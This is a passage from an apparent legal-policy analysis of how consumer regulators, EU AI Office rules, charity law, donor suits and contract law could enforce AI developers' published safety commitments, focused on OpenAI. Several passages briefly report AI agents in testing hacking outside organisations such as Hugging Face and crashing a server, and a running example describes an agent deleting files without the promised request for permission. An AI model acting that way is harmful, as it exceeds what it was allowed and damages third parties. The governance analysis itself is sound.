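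The disputed clause on misalignment safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would be a weaker basis for such a claim. A court could check compliance against company records, but OpenAI put the clause under the heading "guidelines" and has called its wording ambiguous, so the company could deny that the commitment was firm. It would also be hard to show that consumers choose a chatbot because of how OpenAI protects itself from its own models.

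Both documents may also fall outside the EU's definition of a code of conduct, because a single company wrote each of them. The EU defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules that "defines the behaviour of traders who undertake to be bound by the code". The plural "traders" suggests rules that several companies share, such as an industry code. But a "set of rules" need not be an agreement, and the directive elsewhere recognizes that a single trader can be responsible for a code. The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have settled the question. The industry-code reading is more natural, since otherwise almost any company policy could count as a code.

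Consumers would still have a claim under that reading, because the directive's general rule also covers deception about "the extent of the trader's commitments", whether or not they are in a code. An association could argue that OpenAI had misled consumers about how far it was committed to objectivity. It would need to show that OpenAI's statements were deceptive, not just that OpenAI had breached a commitment.

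Consumer groups have challenged promises about a company's conduct before. In 2010 the consumer center in Hamburg sued the supermarket chain Lidl over advertisements about fair working conditions at its suppliers. Lidl belonged to an industry initiative with a shared code on labor standards. The consumer center cited evidence of poor conditions at factories in Bangladesh, and Lidl withdrew the advertisements before the court ruled.

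### The EU's code of practice for AI models

AI developers also have a shared code, which fits the definition better than their own documents do. On July 10, 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

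Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. The safety chapter commits signatories to write and follow a framework for managing the most severe risks, and to report each new model's risks and any serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

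If a signatory told consumers that it followed the code and then skipped a required risk assessment, a consumer association could try to use Article 6(2)(b), but it would have to show that the breach affected consumers' decisions. The association would have an easier case against a company that falsely claimed to have signed, because the European Union bans that claim in all circumstances.

The AI Office enforces the AI Act rather than the code. It may monitor whether companies follow the code, but a company that departs from the code has not necessarily broken the Act, because it can show compliance in another way. But a company that signs the code tells the AI Office in detail what it considers adequate, and would find that awkward to disown later.

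Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models, require companies to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

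The AI Office reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which calls technical compliance dialogues the "first tool of choice." The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its resources are modest. An official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

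In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them, since its duties on developers are tied to placing models on the EU market. At least one of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

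### What outsiders can ask the AI Office to do

Most outsiders have no formal way to complain that a developer has broken its duties as a provider of general-purpose models. These duties, set out in Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, include assessing and reducing severe risks. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints from any person or organization about certain AI systems, but not about breaches of these three articles.

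According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), only "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, may formally complain about the model's developer. These companies know the model well and have a direct interest in its safety, but they also depend on the developer they would be accusing. People who work with a developer can report violations anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. A watchdog group can only write to the AI Office and hope that it acts, so in this respect the Midas Project would be no better off in the EU than in California.

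A consumer association may also be able to use the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which adds itself to the list of laws that qualified entities can enforce under the Representative Actions Directive. An association could therefore ask a national court to order a developer to assess a model's risks properly, provided that failing to do so might harm consumers. The developer would answer that the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The association could reply that legislators listed the whole Act, without excluding those duties.

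No court appears to have decided this point. The association's argument fits the wording of the list, but judges may hesitate to let courts in 27 countries interpret technical duties that legislators chose one specialist body, the AI Office, to enforce. Judges could reduce the risk of conflicting rulings by pausing a case while the AI Office investigates.

### The United Kingdom

British law also prohibits misleading consumers, but it gives its main regulator stronger powers than the FTC has. The guidance *Unfair commercial practices* explains that the rules cover anything a business does that could affect consumers' decisions, which is broad enough to include publishing a specification that consumers might rely on.

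Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it without going to court. The fine can be up to 10% of the company's worldwide turnover, even for a first violation. In the running example, the CMA could act on the developer's false claim if the developer sells the agent to consumers.

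The CMA chooses its own cases. The first eight it opened under these powers, in November 2025, were about online pricing and sales tactics. The consumer group Which? can ask a court to stop a company from breaking consumer law, but it cannot impose fines. An AI safety group has no such power and would have to persuade the CMA, Which? or another authorized enforcer to take up its complaint.

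## Charity regulators: the agreements between OpenAI and two attorneys general

Consumer authorities can usually act on a broken commitment only if it was likely to mislead customers. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have an additional power over OpenAI because a charity controls the company. In October 2025, OpenAI made 20 commitments to them so that they would not oppose its restructuring. OpenAI cannot change these commitments on its own, as it can its safety framework. The commitments leave out most of what the company publishes about its models, and only the two attorneys general can enforce them.

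### Why charities have a public enforcer

If a company's directors misuse its money, its shareholders can sue. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually the public or a large part of it, so nobody in particular can insist that it spend its money properly. English law addressed this centuries ago by having the attorney general sue on the public's behalf, and American states adopted the same solution.

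OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that controls the business, is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, so both states supervise it. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's law also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

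An attorney general can use these powers to ask a court whether the directors used the charity's money and authority for its stated purpose, without having to find a misled customer. Other people can rarely bring that question to court. The exceptions are some donors and people with a special interest in the charity, whom the next section covers.

The Charity Commission, which is independent of ministers, is the main charity regulator in England and Wales. Under the Charities Act 2011, it can open an inquiry, demand documents, suspend or remove trustees (the people who run a charity) and appoint an interim manager. It can do this without going to court, though trustees can appeal to a tribunal. An American attorney general normally has to persuade a judge to remove a charity's directors.

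The Commission has sometimes been slow to use these powers. In 2010 it began looking into the Cup Trust, which donors used in a tax avoidance scheme. The trust had taken in £176 million and given about £55,000 to good causes. The Commission closed the case in 2012 and appointed an interim manager only in 2013, after newspapers had exposed the scheme.

### How the two officials gained leverage

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a business under the nonprofit's control in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed to separate the two. The business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would make grants in fields such as health and education.

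According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of the plan's critics, this plan would have ended nearly all oversight of the business by the attorneys general. Their charity powers extend only to the nonprofit and whatever it controls.

Bloomberg Law's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, both had the power to sue over OpenAI's restructuring plan. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the plan. After she and Bonta pressed OpenAI, the company announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

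OpenAI completed the revised restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It holds Class N shares, which let it appoint the PBC's directors. Almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board.

### What the California memorandum requires

The memorandum of understanding between the California attorney general and the nonprofit, dated October 27, 2025, has 28 clauses (California Department of Justice, 2025). The PBC did not sign it, although many clauses concern its conduct. If the PBC broke one, the attorney general would have to pursue the nonprofit for failing to make it comply.

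Clause 8 may be the most powerful. When the PBC's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not investors' financial interests. On other subjects, the board can decide how to weigh competing interests (Claims Journal, 2026).

A director who approved an unsafe model to meet a sales target would therefore break the rule, but few directors would put that reason in writing. They could say instead that releasing the model served the mission by keeping OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals, and an attorney general would find that claim hard to disprove.

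Clauses 9 to 11 concern the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The nonprofit and the PBC must sign a contract giving the committee a right to approve the PBC's actions on safety, and must send the attorney general a copy. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board.

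These clauses give the committee authority but do not specify when the committee must use it. An attorney general who thought the committee should have stopped a dangerous release would have to show that its members breached their general duties of loyalty and care, and courts give directors considerable latitude on those duties.

Clause 4 concerns the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Under the clause, the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use" to carry out its mission. The better reading is that OpenAI promised to use the principles as well as publish them, because the state would gain almost nothing from the publication of a document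 that OpenAI ignored, though OpenAI could argue that it promised only to keep the document on its website. Even on the better reading, the promise to assist a rival may not be binding. Not For Private Gain concluded that it would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

Other clauses help the attorney general monitor OpenAI. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available twice a year. The PBC must report publicly at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. The nonprofit must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to:

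- a change in who controls the PBC
- a change in the PBC's mission
- an amendment that removes its sole right to appoint PBC directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The notice period gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. The nonprofit pays his office's reasonable costs of reviewing these changes, including outside experts, but doesn't have to pay for an investigation of a safety failure.

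The Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes over the memorandum. The memorandum sets no penalties, so the attorney general would probably ask the court to order OpenAI to comply. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. This is its main advantage over California's SB 53, since OpenAI responded to that law by writing a separate, narrower compliance document.

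### What Delaware's statement adds

Jennings obtained nearly the same commitments as a condition of issuing a Statement of No Objection. Delaware has no counterpart to California's clauses on keeping OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in that state. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary is firmer about the Charter, describing the PBC as "using the principles" to carry out its mission.

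Delaware law also defines the duties of the directors of both the nonprofit and the PBC. If the safety committee ignored a serious danger, Jennings could sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery, whose judges specialize in disputes about directors. If a future California attorney general agreed to end the memorandum, Delaware's conditions would remain. In Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, Jennings said she and Bonta would sue if necessary.

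### Which published commitments the agreements cover

The agreements name OpenAI's mission and its Charter, but they protect even these less than they seem to. Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. Clause 3 of the California memorandum protects the mission as worded in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so OpenAI can describe its mission differently elsewhere without breaking the clause.

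OpenAI (2026) wrote in its June public policy agenda that "five core principles" guide its work, beginning with democratization. The memorandum does not mention them. OpenAI could keep the Charter online while relying in practice on a newer document that it can change freely.

The memorandum names neither the Preparedness Framework nor the Model Spec, and clause 25 excludes any terms not in the text. The Preparedness Framework is still relevant because the "risk thresholds" in clause 11 are presumably the framework's, and because the safety committee oversees OpenAI's safety processes, which must include the framework. If the PBC's directors skipped one of its safeguards to release a model sooner, an attorney general could use that as evidence that they had put revenue before the mission, though the departure from the framework would not be enough by itself.

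OpenAI had not set out safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the highest level in its framework, but said it would update the framework before any model reached that level. In a September assessment, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had classed its Astra model as critical in cybersecurity without making the update. OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training and testing and promised to revise the framework. It seems to have broken a published commitment, then taken reasonable steps to limit the damage. Under the agreements, neither attorney general could sue over such a breach without also showing that directors had considered profit or neglected their duties.

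The agreements less clearly cover the Model Spec. If OpenAI secretly compromised ChatGPT's objectivity, for example, it would break a promise in the Spec, but a judge might not consider that a safety or security issue. OpenAI has not published how it interprets that phrase. Clause 12 commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others, which could cover some of its models' behavior, but it sets no standard for how much OpenAI must do.

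If the developer in the running example had signed the same memorandum, the attorney general could ask why the safety committee let it release an agent that had done badly in the company's own tests. But he could not use the memorandum to enforce the published promise that the agent will ask first.

### Outsiders can only petition

Clause 23 limits the memorandum's terms to the two parties, so customers, employees and victims such as Hugging Face cannot rely on those terms. Jennings is not a party to California's agreement either.

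In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, asked Bonta to revisit the deal. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the group wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether its board was independent enough. One member said that evidence increasingly suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta while seeking his approval. The memorandum does not require Bonta to grant such requests or explain a refusal.

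### How the agreements have worked so far

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with each of the 20 commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and, mostly because OpenAI discloses so little, could only presume compliance with eight more. It rated three "potentially noncompliant," one partially compliant, and the other three uncertain or too early to judge. It found no definite breach. Lawyers at Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, who had criticized the restructuring, wrote the assessment from public information.

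The most encouraging evidence is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the safety committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. But the committee already had this authority before the memorandum, and it is unclear when or why the committee used it.

The attack on Hugging Face tested the agreements more severely. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) quotes Bonta as saying, when the restructuring went through, that the concessions his office had secured ensured "safety will be prioritized". The attack came less than nine months later. Not For Private Gain reports that on June 27 OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was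 not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

These were safety decisions, and the coalition rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant with clause 8 partly because of them. A breach would be difficult to prove because the clause applies to the PBC's directors, and employees seem to have made the decisions. It is not publicly known whether the directors or the safety committee knew about the earlier problems. The clause also prohibits commercial motives, not mistakes. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

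The PBC may also have breached clause 13, which requires it to provide the staff and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any dedicated staff to oversee the PBC, and the safety committee's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The clause's weakness is that the nonprofit decides what it needs, and it may never ask for much because nearly the same people sit on both boards.

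The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the deal, called this the bare minimum, because the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Christiano's expertise could still make a difference, particularly if he joins Kolter in pressing for more information about OpenAI's tests.

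Both attorneys general have investigated OpenAI since the attack. Delaware, like California, has subpoenaed the company, as Baker reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Neither official appears to have sued under the agreements. Bonta sued in November under consumer law instead, which makes sense because that law offers penalties and lets him sue the PBC directly.

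### The limits of relying on charity law

This kind of oversight works only if a charity controls the developer. No charity controls Google, Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic, so attorneys general cannot supervise those companies' safety decisions in the same way.

Even OpenAI's arrangement may not last. The nonprofit keeps control of the PBC only while it holds its Class N shares, and its board can give them up. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and new investors may want the nonprofit to have less power. Bonta would get 21 days' notice of a change of control and could argue in court that the directors were betraying the mission.

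The officials must also have the will and the staff to act. Delaware had a reputation for being fairly hands-off with companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). In 2025 Bonta asked a federal judge to drop him from Musk's suit, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). His request had a reasonable legal basis, since the Eleventh Amendment bars most private suits against states in federal court.

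The recent subpoenas suggest that both offices are now active. But investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and checking the safety decisions of a company that size takes expertise that few state offices have. The offices' regular meetings with OpenAI are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have raised possible breaches.

Much of the officials' leverage came from OpenAI's need for their consent. In September 2025, while the review was still open, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Sam Altman about children's safety. He also said the company had sent some of its top people to meet his office, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Fourteen months later, he accused OpenAI in court of obstructing his investigation. By then OpenAI had the approval it wanted, though a company facing a lawsuit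 also has other reasons to be guarded.

Bonta might be able to reopen the deal. He agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had disclosed all facts material to his review. If EyesOnOpenAI's suspicions proved correct, he could argue that it had not. Reversing the restructuring would be drastic because OpenAI has since raised $122 billion, so a judge would be more likely to order a narrower remedy, such as changes to the board.

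Bonta could probably have obtained more in 2025. OpenAI agreed to notify him in advance if it moves its headquarters out of California, but not if it weakens the Preparedness Framework. If its stock market listing requires any change that OpenAI must notify him about, he will have a second chance to ask for notice of changes that weaken the framework.

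## Donors: Musk v. Altman

Donors are among the few private people who may be able to sue a charity for abandoning its purpose. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued it on this ground in a federal court in California. In January 2026 the judge ruled that he had standing. In May a jury advised her that he had sued too late, and she dismissed the case without deciding whether OpenAI had broken any promise to him.

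### What Musk gave and what he says OpenAI promised

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and paid $12.7 million toward OpenAI's office space, with the last payment in September 2020. In its motion, OpenAI (2025) put the total donations it received from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, so Musk supplied more than 25% of them.

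Musk claims that his gifts had two conditions. OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and it would make its technology open source, meaning free for others to use and modify. Nobody drew up a gift agreement, so the evidence is mostly emails. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing about how to raise more capital, Musk told the others, "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission.)

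Musk had already given most of the money by then. He left the board in February 2018 but kept paying for the offices. After OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there.

Musk sued in August 2024, mainly for breach of charitable trust. He argued that his gifts had created a trust, a binding obligation to use property for a particular charitable purpose, and that OpenAI had violated it. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound. He also wanted Altman removed from the board.

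In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She called Musk's chance of success "a toss-up", largely because there was no contract or gift document, according to Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail ...* She offered a fast trial and said the balance would tip toward Musk if the donations had created a trust. She dismissed a separate self-dealing claim against OpenAI's directors because neither Musk nor his co-plaintiff, a former director, was still involved in running OpenAI. Any standing Musk had therefore came from his donations.

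### Why the judge let a donor sue

OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to end the case before trial, arguing that only the attorney general, not a donor like Musk, could enforce the alleged trust. She disagreed, and her reasoning began with *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964). In that case, a minority of a college's trustees sued to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school. Before *Holt*, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California.

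The California Supreme Court let the trustees sue because an attorney general may not find out about misconduct and has too many other duties to supervise every charity closely. The court saw "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power". It did not want the general public to harass charities with lawsuits, but trustees are few and already have a duty to look after the charity. Justice Roger Traynor added that donors who direct their gifts to particular purposes also have an interest in those purposes. That remark was not necessary to the decision, so it did not bind later courts.

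In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA on the condition that it support basic research. If UCLA failed to meet the terms, the money would go to another University of California medical school. The donor sued, alleging that UCLA had not appointed anyone qualified, and an appeals court held that the attorney general's power did not prevent the suit.

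OpenAI argued that *L.B. Research* applies only to donors with a reversionary interest (a right to get the property back). Gonzalez Rogers answered that the money in that case would have gone to another school, not back to the donor. This is a good answer, but other decisions supported OpenAI. In 2007 a California appeals court called it "well established" that someone who creates a charitable trust and keeps no reversionary interest cannot enforce it, and two federal judges had since read *L.B. Research* as OpenAI did. Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss these decisions in her order.

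Gonzalez Rogers relied instead on the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it but don't have to. The Second Restatement, published in 1959, let people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust sue, but excluded the settlor, the person who created the trust. The Third Restatement's 2012 version of the rule expressly includes the settlor. *Holt* had drawn on the Second Restatement, and California courts have since treated the Third as an update of the Second, so she applied the new rule.

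OpenAI objected that no California court had adopted this change, which the Third Restatement itself describes as a departure from tradition. A federal judge is supposed to apply state law as it stands, not predict how it will change. The objection is serious, and the California Supreme Court might disagree with Gonzalez Rogers. Her second reason was that Musk had a special interest anyway, because he had kept a right to advise on where his money went and had some evidence that he attached conditions to it. A donor with written conditions, as in *L.B. Research*, would have much firmer standing than Musk did.

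### Gifts through intermediaries

Musk donated to OpenAI through intermediaries. At first he gave to YC.org, a charity that accepted money for OpenAI while OpenAI waited for tax-exempt status. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Someone who gives to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money. The donor can recommend a charity to receive it, but the fund has no legal duty to follow the recommendation.

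OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore lost any legal interest in the money before OpenAI received any of it. It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a donor's suit over a fund's allegedly excessive fees. Gonzalez Rogers found that case different. Pinkert had no right to advise on the money that paid the fees, whereas Musk had a right to recommend that his money go to OpenAI and had done so. Musk was also suing the charity that ultimately received the money, for ignoring the terms of the gift. Nobody had identified an instance in which an intermediary refused to pass on Musk's money. She added that a ruling for OpenAI would greatly reduce the enforcement of charitable trusts.

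The judge was probably right that Musk had a real stake in what happened to the money. She did less to answer OpenAI's related argument that the intermediaries owned the money when they donated it, so only they could attach conditions. OpenAI said there was no evidence that they had. A donor who wants enforceable terms should give directly, under a signed agreement.

### Whether the gifts created a trust

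A donor who has standing to enforce a trust must still prove that the trust exists. Under the Third Restatement, a gift to a charity for a specific purpose, such as medical research, creates a trust, but a gift for the charity's general purposes does not.

OpenAI argued that Musk's supposed conditions merely repeated public commitments in its certificate of incorporation and its Charter. Every donor gives on the understanding that the charity will follow its stated mission, so if that were enough to create a trust, every donor could claim one. OpenAI also noted that its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts, and that Musk had access to them and never objected.

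Gonzalez Rogers replied that a condition can match the charity's existing mission. A gift to a research hospital for medical research can create a trust even though the hospital does medical research anyway. Musk could likewise have donated on the condition that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open-source. Whether he had done so was a disputed question of fact, which she left for trial.

### Too late

The trial began on April 27, 2026, and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. OpenAI's lawyers said Musk's gifts came without conditions.

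MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) explained that the first questions, about time limits, could make the rest unnecessary. FindLaw reports that Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, his claim that the defendants had unfairly profited at his expense. Each period began when he discovered the alleged wrong or should have discovered it. Since he sued in August 2024, he would lose the trust claim if he had discovered the alleged wrong, or should have, before August 2021.

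Musk said he realized what had happened only around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which OpenAI announced in January 2023. But Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". His best reply was that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how far the change went. There was no evidence, for example, that Altman had told him how much of the nonprofit's property had moved to the subsidiary.

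The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims had been filed too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would have difficulty because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. A law professor told Bloomberg Law in *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the Ninth Circuit would formally review the judge's decision, not the jury's.

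The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) confirms that the jury answered only the questions about timing, so no court has decided whether Musk attached conditions to his gifts, whether they created a trust, or whether OpenAI violated it. The jury also did not decide on OpenAI's defense that Musk himself had acted improperly by hiring away its staff to build a rival.

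The standing ruling remains in place, but as a trial judge's decision it does not bind other courts. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit would have to find that Musk met the federal requirement of a concrete injury, so it might have to consider the donor-advised funds. It could then uphold the dismissal because Musk sued too late, without deciding whether California law lets donors sue.

Time limits make it hard to challenge an organization that moves away from its commitments slowly and in public. A donor who sues at the first worrying sign may have too little evidence, but waiting for clear evidence may mean missing the deadline. A secret breach is easier to challenge years later, because the time limit usually doesn't start running until the donor has reason to suspect the breach. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so the attorney general is better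 placed than a donor to act against gradual change.

### When a published commitment becomes a term of a gift

A donor can enforce only the terms of their own gift. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and its Model Spec in 2024, years after Musk's last payment, so neither could have been a condition of his donations. OpenAI's founders agreed early on that "safety should be a first-class requirement", but Musk did not claim that this was a condition. According to Law360, Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly kept evidence about AI safety out of the trial and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it.

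A future donor could do better with a gift agreement that required a nonprofit developer to follow a particular version of its safety framework, tell the donor before changing it, and transfer any unspent money to another charity if it broke the agreement. The agreement should name the version because the developer could otherwise comply by weakening the framework. OpenAI made a similar change to its certificate of incorporation, where it wrote in 2015 that it would "seek to open source technology" but in 2020 that it would seek to "distribute" the technology. Both versions added "when applicable".

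A published commitment might also become relevant if a nonprofit quotes it in a fundraising appeal. California's charitable solicitation law requires charities to use donations for the purposes they declared when asking for them. However, OpenAI cited several decisions holding that only the attorney general, or someone acting with that office's permission, can enforce this duty. Gonzalez Rogers based Musk's standing on other grounds.

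In the running example, a donor to the developer would have no claim over the deleted files unless the gift had been conditional on the agent asking first. Few donors are likely to have the leverage to get such a condition. OpenAI's nonprofit hardly needs donations, since its stake in the business is worth roughly $200 billion, and investors and customers fund most of its competitors. Donors matter more to small nonprofit labs and to new organizations, as OpenAI was when Musk paid its rent.

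### When the donor is a competitor

OpenAI called Musk, who launched the AI company xAI in 2023, "a frustrated commercial competitor". In February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, then said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its planned conversion, according to Meyer. Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony", because Musk warned about the risks of a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit company in the same field.

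A competitor with standing can harm a developer by demanding internal documents, frightening investors and insisting on terms that help the competitor's own business. If Musk had enforced his open-source condition, OpenAI's rivals could have used its technology for free. The public might also have been less safe, since a developer cannot recall a dangerous model after publishing its weights. *Holt* is only partly reassuring. Like trustees, donors who attach conditions are few, but they don't share trustees' duty to act in the charity's interest.

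On the other hand, *Holt*'s concern about relying on one official applies well to OpenAI. Bonta declined to let Musk sue in the state's name. He and his Delaware counterpart later obtained the agreements that kept the nonprofit in control, but Musk's suit may have strengthened their position. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, described the prospect of a trial as "a pretty big impediment" to the conversion, partly because directors could be personally liable if a court later found it illegal. The suit also made Brockman's notes public and put OpenAI's leaders under oath.

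Musk's motives would have mattered less if he had asked only for money to go to the charity, but he also wanted to remove a rival's chief executive and dismantle its corporate structure. Courts could let competitors sue but reduce the risk of them using the case to hurt a rival. They could let donors enforce only written conditions, direct any money to the charity, and give the attorney general a chance to take over the case or object to the remedy. Musk would probably have failed the requirement for written conditions, because he never put his in a gift agreement. A donor who had done so would have a legitimate claim even if he also ran a competing company.

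## Third-party beneficiaries: Doe v. Wal-Mart

Unlike Musk, who had given OpenAI money, most of the people whom a developer's commitments might protect have no dealings with the developer. Under contract law, usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The main exception is for third-party beneficiaries, outsiders who may enforce a contract because the parties meant it to benefit them. In 2005 factory workers from five countries tried to use this exception against Wal-Mart, which had written a code of conduct into its contracts with their employers. They lost because the courts found that Wal-Mart had not promised to enforce the code.

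### A right to inspect

Wal-Mart's 1992 code, "Standards for Suppliers", required foreign suppliers to follow local law and industry standards on pay, hours, child labor, forced labor and discrimination. In a paragraph headed "Right of Inspection", Wal-Mart said that it or its representative "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection of production facilities", to monitor the standards. A supplier that broke the standards or refused an inspection could lose its orders.

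The workers made goods in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua. They alleged that Wal-Mart knew its suppliers often broke the code and did little about it. They said that only 8% of audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that Wal-Mart's inspectors faced pressure to write good reports about bad factories. They also said Wal-Mart's low prices and short deadlines forced suppliers to break the rules. Meanwhile, Wal-Mart told the public that it improved these workers' lives.

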